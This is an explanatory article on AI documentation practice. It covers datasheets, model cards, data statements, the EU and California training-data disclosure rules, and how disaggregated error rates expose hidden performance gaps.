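# AI Documentation Templates: Datasheets, Model Cards, System Cards and Impact Assessments

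## What AI documentation is and where the templates came from

AI documentation is the written record that a company or research group keeps of the datasets, models and products it builds with machine learning. It covers where the data came from, what a model is for, how it did in tests and where it tends to fail. Most such records follow a template, a fixed list of questions or fields. Researchers at Google, Microsoft, IBM and several universities proposed the best-known templates in 2018, and many more followed. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 of them. By their classification, 18 describe datasets (two of those also cover models), three describe models alone, eight describe whole systems and eight describe methods or tasks. They did not try to find every template, but the larger number for datasets fits with those templates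 having come first.

### Dataset, model and system

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) describes a hypothetical university hospital in the American Upper Midwest that helps build DiseaseAlert, a program that reads local tweets and warns doctors about infections that are spreading. It works well, so the university releases the code, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, installs it. There it performs badly, and doctors order unnecessary tests. The developers eventually trace the fault to a component that neither hospital made, a language identifier meant to discard tweets that are not in English. Its makers had trained it only on edited American and British text, and it discarded most of what people in Abuja wrote.

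The dataset here is that edited text, a collection of examples to which people often add labels. The model is the language identifier, the trained component that takes in a tweet and identifies its language. The AI system is DiseaseAlert, the working product, which combines one or more models with the software and rules around them.

One document could not easily cover all three. The Abuja hospital could learn from a record of the dataset whose English the text contains. The identifier's error rate on Nigerian English would belong in a record of the model, because measuring it requires testing the model. Neither record would show that DiseaseAlert runs the identifier first, so a wrong result permanently removes a tweet. The same identifier would do little harm in a tool that only sorted tweets into folders.

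Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) argued in *FactSheets* for documenting AI at the system level. They wrote from the perspective of IBM, which sells AI services over the internet. A speech-to-speech translation service, for example, may combine speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis models, and the customer never uses any of them separately. They argued that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe, and that careful design can make a safe system from unsafe components.

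### Reuse without a record

The Abuja scenario is fictional, but its central fault was common in 2018. Developers often shared datasets and models without recording their origin, purpose or known failures. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of papers from two computational linguistics conferences, in 2009 and 2015, in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which seems to have been English every time. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny et al., 2018) reports an anonymous online survey in which 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model on it. That survey is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with what others reported. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) reports that the documentation shipped with trained models, where there was any, contained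 very little about performance, intended use or pitfalls. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) raises particular concern about new tools that gave ready-made datasets and models to developers with no expertise in machine learning or in the field where they meant to apply it.

Missing documentation also makes faults harder to trace. In a case that Bender and Friedman retell, a program that scored how positive reviews were gave Mexican restaurants lower scores than others with similar star ratings. It had learned word associations from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words. Diagnosing the fault depended on knowing where that text came from.

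The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services that label a photographed face "male" or "female". The services came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a computer vision company based in China. Existing test collections were too skewed toward lighter skin for this purpose. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, another collection. So the two researchers assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale with six skin types, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. The table gives the percentage of faces in each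 group that each service got wrong.

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The services' average results look respectable, but disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group, is needed to find the gap of 34.4 percentage points between IBM's error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Splitting results only by skin type would still be misleading for Face++, which had a lower error rate for darker-skinned men than for any other group.

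Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained some of the gap. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru could only guess at the cause, since none of the three companies named its training data in its documentation. Microsoft acknowledged in its description that the service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms. But none of the companies reported results on an existing benchmark, so a customer could discover the gap only by repeating the study.

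A form with a space for test results would not necessarily have exposed the problem. IJB-A covers 500 people, of whom 4.4%, or about 22, are darker-skinned women. On a test with one photograph of each person, a service that misjudged a third of those women would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of its overall score. A company could have reported that score honestly without noticing the problem. The template has to call for results by group, and somebody has to build a test set with enough people in each group to make those results reliable. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, also co-wrote the datasheets and model cards papers, and model cards call for this breakdown.

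### What the templates borrowed

The template authors borrowed from industries that had long sold products whose insides buyers cannot see. Gebru and colleagues took the datasheet from electronics, where every component, down to the simplest capacitor, comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They compared how faults spread in the two fields. Small flaws in a capacitor may be harmless in one circuit and ruinous in another, and the harm a skewed dataset does similarly depends on the model trained on it.

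Holland and colleagues preferred the food label as a model. The US Congress made the "Nutrition Facts" panel compulsory on many foods in 1990. In one survey, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when deciding what to buy or eat. Five years after the law, about a third said they had stopped buying some product because of what they read there. Consumers also found the "Daily Value" percentages confusing. These findings are self-reported and concern food shoppers, so they are a fairly loose guide to how engineers will treat a dataset label.

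IBM's researchers borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport. The supplier states in writing that a product meets a standard and reports the evidence. It runs the tests itself, often without a legal duty to, whereas certification requires an outside tester. The practice of reporting results by group came from medicine. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration rule requiring drug makers to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

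Impact assessments, by contrast, come from law. US law requires an environmental impact statement before large construction work begins. According to Arnold and colleagues, the statement covers good and bad effects on things like air quality, endangered species and the local economy, and goes to both federal agencies and the public. By 2018, several groups had called for a version for algorithms, including the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. Privacy law has its own version, the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires before high-risk uses of personal data. Both kinds of assessment are used to predict effects on people, whereas a datasheet or a food label describes something that already exists.

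Electronics datasheets are backed by international standards for testing components, and food labels are backed by a statute. Machine learning had neither in 2018. Mitchell and colleagues observed that the field had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting them, so the new templates borrowed the form of these earlier documents but left the choice of test largely to whoever filled them in. Arnold and colleagues warned that a supplier free to pick its own metrics and conditions may pick the flattering ones. They wanted precise common definitions so that customers could repeat the tests.

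### From datasheets to ABOUT ML

The main proposals appeared within about thirteen months.

- March 2018: the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* offered a general questionnaire for any dataset, from the reason for making it to its upkeep.
- May 2018: the Dataset Nutrition Label added automation, with seven modules that run from a compulsory block of basic facts to statistics and charts that software can generate.
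- August 2018: IBM's FactSheets moved the subject from the parts to the finished service, with the supplier declaring its purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance to the customer.
- October 2018: model cards added a record of one or two pages for a trained model, with test results by group.
- December 2018: data statements, in print after a first submission in May, added the people behind a language dataset, both those who produced the words and those who labelled them.
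- April 2019: the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large technology companies, launched ABOUT ML to merge these efforts into common guidance.

A data statement records in prose why the curators of a language dataset chose its texts, which variety of the language the texts contain, and when, where and for whom people produced them. It also gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of speakers and annotators, where this information is known and can be published without exposing individuals. Bender and Friedman wanted a long version with each dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every paper that uses it. They estimated that the writing takes two or three hours once the information is available, though collecting it may take far longer.

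The Dataset Nutrition Label is closer to a dashboard than a questionnaire. Its prototype handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows, and Holland and colleagues tried it on a dataset from the news organisation ProPublica. One module compares a column with outside data, such as the census, to find variables that may be proxies for something else. This can reveal a problem the dataset's creators never suspected, which a questionnaire will not do. However, it cannot show why they left something out.

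By 2019 a team that wanted to document its work had several overlapping forms to choose from and little guidance on choosing. According to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, researchers who had written the datasheets and model cards papers approached the organisation about continuing their work there, and two IBM researchers approached it separately. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) describes a project with a steering committee of 30, rounds of public comment, and panels of people who are affected by technology but seldom consulted by its makers. The panels addressed gaps in the earlier work. Most of the corporate proposals came from large multinational companies, civil rights organisations had often had no part in the research, and nobody had recorded what people affected by these systems would like to see in the documents. At the launch, Partnership on AI (2019) said its recommendations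 would become best practices only with a large body of evidence that they work. The project summarised recommendations for teams to adapt rather than choosing one template. Several of its chapters had reached version 1.0 by the middle of 2021, according to Partnership on AI's *About This Document and Version Numbering*.

The worked examples in these papers reflect the period when they were written, since each describes a system that does one job. Model cards came with sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector, and FactSheets came with samples for a fingerprint checker and a tool that finds trending topics. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card guidance predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated structure for reporting safety evaluations.

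### Two purposes

All these proposals are meant to make builders reflect while they work and to inform people who did not build the dataset, model or system. To prompt reflection, Gebru and colleagues ask a dataset's creators to read every question before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan if they find a problem, and then to answer each part at the relevant stage. They also want users to learn enough to judge whether the dataset suits their task. Raji and Yang describe the same distinction as one between process (the steps people follow) and artifact (the resulting document).

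A document can inform readers without prompting a dataset's creators to reflect on their work. The datasheets paper includes an example in its appendix, a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of photographs from 2007. Gebru and colleagues compiled it long afterwards from the creators' existing documentation. It informs readers well, but it came too late to make the people who gathered the photographs reconsider their choices. Automation would also remove the prompt to reflect, so Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets. The makers of the nutrition label, who mainly wanted to help data specialists choose and check data, welcomed automation.

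The opposite failure is a thorough document that stays inside the company. Its writers may have changed their design because of it, but outsiders learn nothing from it. Winecoff and Bogen separate documentation from transparency for this reason, and add that a published document may omit important details that the internal one contains. They also note that readers may not learn much from what is published. The technical reports on the language models Llama 2 and GPT-4 can exceed 50 pages of dense prose, which is useful to researchers but hard for almost everyone else to follow.

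The two purposes can also conflict. Reflection requires candour, but a candid note about a possible harm becomes a legal risk once outsiders can read it. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, the researchers also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts.

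It is uncertain how much reflection a document causes. Winecoff and Bogen summarise a study in which practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns as soon as the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to work out what to do about them.

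## Datasheets: documenting the data

Gebru and colleagues sorted the datasheet's questions into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The order roughly follows the life of a dataset. Most questions need a description rather than a yes or no, and teams skip those that do not apply. The makers of a weather dataset, for example, can skip the questions about consent.

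### The seven groups of questions

The motivation questions cover who made the dataset, why they made it and who paid for it. A typical one is "Was there a specific task in mind?" In the Abuja scenario, developers who read an honest answer for the edited American and British text might have known not to rely on it for tweets from Nigeria. Readers can use the funder's name to check for a conflict of interest, such as a company paying for the data that will test its own product.

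Composition is one of the longest groups of questions. It covers the number of examples, their labels, known errors, and whether they are a sample of something larger. If the data concern people, the creators should identify subpopulations and give the share of each. Giving these shares would have exposed the skew toward lighter skin in IJB-A and Adience before anyone reported an average accuracy on them. If a dataset consists partly of links, such as a list of tweets, the creators should say whether the linked material will stay online and whether an archived copy exists. If the material disappears and there is no archived copy, two teams that download the dataset a year apart may train on different data.

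The collection questions cover how and over what period the creators got the data, who gathered it and how much those people were paid. One question distinguishes data observed directly from data that people reported about themselves or that a model inferred, such as a guess at a person's age. Without that answer, a later user may treat guesses as measurements. Gebru and colleagues also want the datasheet to include the exact wording that people agreed to and a description of how they can withdraw consent. The wording matters because a patient who let a hospital study her scans has not necessarily agreed to let a company train a commercial product on them.

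One sample question about preprocessing is whether the team kept the raw data. Some methods reduce a text to word counts, which makes the result useless for any task that depends on word order. If the team has deleted the original text, nobody can recover that order.

Gebru and colleagues added the questions about uses after testing earlier drafts, including one on whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. They concede that creators cannot foresee every misuse, so a blank answer is weak evidence that a use is safe. The answers on distribution, which cover licences, third-party restrictions and export controls, can stop a company from building a product on data it has no right to use. The maintenance questions cover corrections, deletions and how users will hear of them. If a university removes someone's photograph from a dataset after a complaint, copies that others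 have already downloaded will still contain it, and those users will not know to delete it unless they are notified.

### A worked example: Labeled Faces in the Wild

The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild describes 13,233 photographs of 5,749 named people, taken from online news articles. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst made the collection to test software that checks whether two photographs show the same person.

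The answer on subpopulations is useful. The creators had published no breakdown, so Gebru and colleagues took one from a 2014 Michigan State University study in which three crowd workers labelled each image. By those labels, 77.5% of the subjects are men, 83.5% are White and 1.57% are aged 20 or under. Someone developing an attendance system for schools could see from this that a high score on the collection is almost no evidence that the system will work on children. The answer also makes clear that the gender labels record how the crowd workers perceived each person. The account of preprocessing is similarly good, because it names the face detector and its settings and explains how the creators dealt with captions that called one man both "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara".

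One question is whether the dataset contains sensitive data, such as biometric data or data that reveal racial origin or religious beliefs. The answer is evasive. It is that the dataset "does not contain confidential information" because all the data came from news stories. But an earlier question already covered confidentiality, and the published photographs, which all come with names, can still reveal people's race or religion.

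The answers on consent are inconsistent. The answer to whether the people in the photographs consented is no, on the grounds that the pictures were already public. The answer to whether anyone notified them is "Unknown", but according to a later answer about withdrawing consent, nobody explicitly informed them. The summary table also lists 5,649 people instead of 5,749.

Gebru and colleagues had no commercial reason to hide anything, and they chose this dataset largely because its creators had documented it unusually well. But the creators had documented their technical work much better than the people in the pictures, and filling in a template years later could not recover the missing information.

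### Layers and machine-readable fields

A complete datasheet is a long run of free text, and not every reader needs all of it. *Data Cards* (2022) describes Google's template, which arranges the material in layers so that someone who wants an overview can stop early and an engineer can continue to the details. The template also replaces some open questions with fixed choices. For the dataset's purpose, the creator marks one of monitoring, research, production or "others", and leaves the unselected options visible so that a product manager can see at a glance that a dataset was for research only. The field for unsuitable uses covers only known problems, since nobody could list every possible use.

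Fixed choices are faster to read and easier to compare, but marking one option out of four takes little thought, which is a drawback if the aim is to make creators reflect.

Software can also process fixed fields. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a scheme for rating datasets in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Part of the record covers how a project uses the data, for example in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Each possible use has a true-or-false value, the place in the paper that supports it, and a written justification. A program can reject any record that lacks one of the three, or search thousands of records for datasets with a given use, both of which are hard to do with prose. However, the program can only check that a justification is present, so someone still has to judge whether it is good.

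### Why the format strains at web scale

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than a billion images, over 75,000 times as many as in Labeled Faces in the Wild. It also reports more than 10 trillion text tokens (words or parts of words) and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

Several of the datasheet's questions cannot practically be answered for a dataset this large. Gebru and colleagues already saw the difficulty in smaller collections, since researchers who scrape websites usually cannot ask the people concerned for their consent or demographic details. They suggested using aggregate demographic figures instead, where possible. The collection of emails from the energy company Enron, for instance, has no demographic record for each employee, but figures exist for the workforce as a whole. No such figures exist for everyone who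 has written on the web.

Copyright raises a similar problem. A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information "often does not exist, and cannot realistically be obtained". The objection is strong for individual works, because copyright arises without registration and so no complete register exists to check a web page against. It is much weaker for websites, because a company that runs its own crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) can record which sites it visited.

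Synthetic data, which an AI model generates to train other models, makes the sources of training data even harder to document. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated such data for GPT-6 Astra. A full account of the data's origins would also have to cover the training data of those three models and of the unnamed internal and outside models that OpenAI used.

Companies also prefer not to disclose some of what they know about their data. Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet could create legal risks and reveal proprietary information, and both concerns have grown. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Naming a source may give evidence to future plaintiffs and show competitors what data to acquire. The index found that training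 data is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

### The EU's public summary

Legislators have settled for something shorter than a datasheet. The EU's AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. This includes companies that release open-source models. The compulsory template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has these fields:

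- General information: the provider, the model, any earlier model it modifies and its release date. For text, images, audio and video, the provider ticks one of three size ranges and describes the type of content. It also gives the languages covered and the latest date of collection.
- Public datasets: a name and link for each large one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest.
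- Private datasets: for data under commercial licence from rights holders, only whether there is any and of what type. For data from other third parties, names are necessary only if they are already public.
- Crawled data: the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of website and a list of the most relevant domain names. These are the top 10% by amount of content, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
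- User data: whether the company trained on it, and which services it came from.
- Synthetic data: the models that generated it.
- Other sources: a description of anything left over, such as examples written or labelled by paid workers.
- Processing: how the company respects opt-outs from text and data mining, and how it keeps out illegal content.

The Commission left out individual works and the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. The size ranges are also so broad that a company that trained on 11 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 100 trillion. If a website is missing from the domain list, its owner can ask whether the company used it, but the Commission only recommends that the company answer.

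The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, could enforce it from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Several large developers appear to have waited for the enforcement date. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the model card for each described the training data only very briefly. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summary on the template by March 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*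 (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before fines became possible.

### One published summary beside a datasheet

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's EU release. The table compares its contents with some of the questions in a datasheet.

| Datasheet question | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| How many examples are there? | The highest size range for text, images, audio and video |
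| Which outside sources does it rely on, and is there an archived version? | Common Crawl, with no version or date; other public datasets by general type |
| Which groups of people does it cover, and in what shares? | "Strong English coverage" and other languages; no shares and no demographic figures |
| Did the people concerned know and agree? | Opt-outs for websites and for users of ChatGPT and Codex |
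| Who did the work, and what did they earn? | OpenAI, its vendors and "experienced professionals"; no numbers or pay |
| How did the creators clean it, and did they keep the raw data? | Filters for quality, safety, duplicates and personal information; nothing on how much they removed or on raw data |
| For which tasks is it unsuitable? | Nothing |

Many of these gaps are in the template, which has no field for pay, unsuitable tasks or raw data, but others are OpenAI's own. In the field for domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" but no domains. The field calls for the names and suggests a downloadable file, so OpenAI would need a generous reading of the Commission's notice, which describes the list as being in "summarized narrative form", to justify this. On commercial licences, the template has boxes for yes and no. OpenAI's version has a third box,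 "Other", which OpenAI ticked, adding a comment about "broad partnerships".

The collection period is also puzzling. In its EU summary, OpenAI reports crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. In its disclosure under California law, it reports that it began collecting data around 2018. The two documents may differ in what they cover. For example, one may include pages that someone else crawled earlier on OpenAI's behalf, but OpenAI left the optional comment field in the EU summary empty.

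Some of the summary is still useful. It names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, so a newspaper can block it through robots.txt, the file where website owners list what crawlers should not visit. It also confirms that OpenAI may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT. But the newspaper cannot find out whether OpenAI already has its archive, which it would need to know first to enforce its copyright.

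These omissions are common. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries in early August 2026 and had assessed 38. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated editions, but did not say which edition they used. Knowing the edition would let a rights holder check whether its pages were included. AIAL also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

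The count had risen to 80 summaries in AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also included 46 models that seemed to need a summary but lacked one. Small developers such as Pleias got the top grades, while GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Developers can evidently complete the template well, though this may be easier for small ones, which may have fewer sources to list and fewer lawsuits to fear.

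Comparing the summaries takes a lot of manual work because each company publishes its summary in its own format and there is no central registry. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* is an outside attempt to fix this, using a table with one row for each field that a company has disclosed. A machine-readable template would have made most of that work unnecessary.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. AIAL, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries.

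### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI that is publicly available to Californians, including free products, and reaches back to releases since the start of 2022. There are exemptions for some security, aviation and national defence systems, but none for small companies. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that the developer's "high-level summary" must cover:

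- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which may be a range, and their types;
- whether the data include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it;
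- the collection period, and when the developer first used the data;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The disclosure this law requires is in some respects closer to a datasheet than the EU template is. A developer must explain what the data are for and why it processed them, and must address copyright and personal information directly. But the law provides no form and doesn't require a list of domains, so a developer can cover a topic in a sentence. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general statute against unfair competition.

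Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also says the law is too vague, and that forced disclosure violates the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation and compelling it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. This reply is hard to dismiss because xAI has already published a California disclosure that names only broad groups of sources, and AIAL's list includes EU summaries for two of its Grok models.

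On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech, which US courts protect less than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in a July brief that the public needs more transparency about these systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

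At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Developers must continue to publish their summaries in the meantime.

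## Model cards: documenting a single model

A datasheet can show that a dataset contains few older people or few darker-skinned women, while a model card should report how much worse the trained model performs on those groups. Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine sections and completed sample cards for their smile detector and a toxicity classifier. The classifier scores how toxic an online comment is, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplies it to websites through Perspective API. Eight of the paper's nine authors listed Google addresses, so the classifier's card is close to a company's account of its own product.

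### The nine sections

The table condenses the two sample cards.

| Section | Smile detector | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 | Jigsaw, 2017 |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people; not for detecting emotion | Helping human moderators, giving feedback to commenters; not for fully automated moderation or judging individuals |
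| Factors | Gender and age, as annotators perceived them | Words for sexual orientation, gender and race |
| Metrics | Four error rates | Pinned AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments |
| Evaluation data | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs | Artificial sentences with identity words swapped in |
| Training data | Another part of CelebA | Proprietary; includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia's, labelled by crowd workers |
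| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together | Results for each identity word, in versions 1 and 5 |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures | Five guiding values; for privacy, the model ignores a commenter's history |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by skin type; only two genders | The artificial sentences cover few kinds of comment |

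The version number under model details matters because results can change between releases. Version 1 of the toxicity classifier did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", as some of its users had already noticed. Jigsaw worked on the problem, and version 5 had far more even results. The card for version 5 would badly mislead anyone whose website still ran version 1, so Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

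"Model Cards for Model Reporting" compares the list of unsuitable uses to the warning labels on food and toys. Its example card for a smile detector rules out judging emotion, because annotators labelled how a face looked, not how the person felt. An employer hoping to measure staff morale by webcam should be able to tell from this entry that the model is unsuitable.

Factors are anything that could change how well the model works, including groups of people, instruments such as the camera and lens, and surroundings such as lighting. The developer lists the factors that probably matter, then the ones it tested, and explains any difference. For the smile detector, the first list includes race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity. The second contains only gender and age, because no public collection of smiling faces had labels for the rest. The card lets readers see this gap, which is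 large given what *Gender Shades* had found about skin type.

Mitchell and colleagues want test sets to be public so that others can repeat the tests, but they accept that training data may be proprietary. In that case, they want the model card to give at least each group's share of the data. They also suggest testing models on people beyond the expected users. For example, a model for a workplace where most people look alike could have one test set that matches the staff and another with children, elderly people and other likely visitors.

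The sample cards are uneven. The smile detector is "particularly intended for younger audiences", but CelebA's labels only divide celebrities into young and old, so the maker of a children's app would learn little from the results. The card's ethical considerations are two short sentences that mention no possible harm. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" introduced both this card and the template, but the card leaves the template's prompts about who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be unanswered.

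### Error rates from a table of right and wrong answers

A classifier with two possible answers can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In an invented example, someone tests a smile detector on 1,000 photographs, half of them of smiling people.

| | Detector's answer: smiling | Detector's answer: not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Really smiling | 450 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) |
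| Really not smiling | 40 false positives (FP) | 460 true negatives (TN) |

The detector is right 910 times, so its accuracy is 91%. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix, and several more useful rates come from it:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 40/500 = 8%. This is the share of unsmiling faces that the detector labels as smiling.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP) = 50/500 = 10%. This is the share of smiles it misses.
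- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 450/500 = 90%. This is the share of smiles it finds, so recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 450/490, or about 92%. This is the share of its "smiling" labels that are correct. The other 8% is the false discovery rate.
- False omission rate = FN / (FN + TN) = 50/510, or about 10%. This is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

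The most important error rate depends on who is reading the model card. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of a surveillance system, its operators may want a low false negative rate, so that it misses few of the people they are looking for. The people under surveillance may care more about false positives, since each one is a wrong identification. The developer should therefore report all the error rates and explain which it prioritized.

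A model card also has to report the threshold. Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone chooses the score above which the answer counts as yes. The smile card uses 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would produce fewer false positives but more missed smiles, without any change to the model. Mitchell and colleagues would like online cards to have a slider so that readers can see this trade-off.

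Pinned AUC, the measure on the toxicity card, doesn't require choosing a threshold. Ordinary AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Measuring it separately for each identity word can miss a serious fault. Suppose toxic comments containing "gay" score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.7, while other toxic comments score 0.6. The ranking is perfect among comments containing "gay", but the harmless ones still score higher than toxic comments without the word. Pinned AUC mixes each group's comments with a sample from the rest, so this fault lowers the result.

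### How an average hides a group

Mitchell and colleagues want these rates broken down by one characteristic at a time ("unitary" results) and by combinations, such as older men ("intersectional" results). The next table, also invented, shows how many of 1,000 photographs that a detector labelled "smiling" were labelled wrongly.

| People in the photographs | Labelled "smiling" | Wrong | False discovery rate |
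|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Younger men | 350 | 14 | 4% |
| Older women | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Older men | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% |

The average of 5.8% looks fine. Splitting by gender gives 4% for women and 8.5% for men, and splitting by age gives 4% for younger people and 13% for older ones. Neither split reveals the 40% among older men, because the first averages them with younger men and the second with older women. The real smile card has a milder version of the same pattern, with a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for the other groups.

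A court made the same mistake in a hiring case. Mitchell and colleagues retell the 1976 case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

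Error rates are less precise for small groups. If a model makes 20 errors in 50 photographs, its measured error rate is 40%, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from about 28% to 54%. With 4 errors in 10, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. Dividing the data by more attributes leaves fewer examples in each group, so intersectional results can be misleading without intervals. The smile card includes intervals, which the researchers calculated by repeatedly resampling the test results and measuring how much the rates varied.

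The choice of rate also affects whether a model looks fair. A model satisfies equality of opportunity, one definition of fairness, if its false negative rates are equal across groups, and equality of odds if its false positive rates are equal too. But a detector can meet both definitions and still have very different precision across groups. The detector with 90% recall and an 8% false positive rate has a precision of about 92% in a group where half the photographs show smiles. In a group where only a tenth do, 1,000 photographs produce 90 true positives and 72 false positives, so precision drops to 56%. A developer who reports only false negative and false positive rates can truthfully call the model even-handed, even though nearly half of its "smiling" labels in the second group are wrong.

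### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

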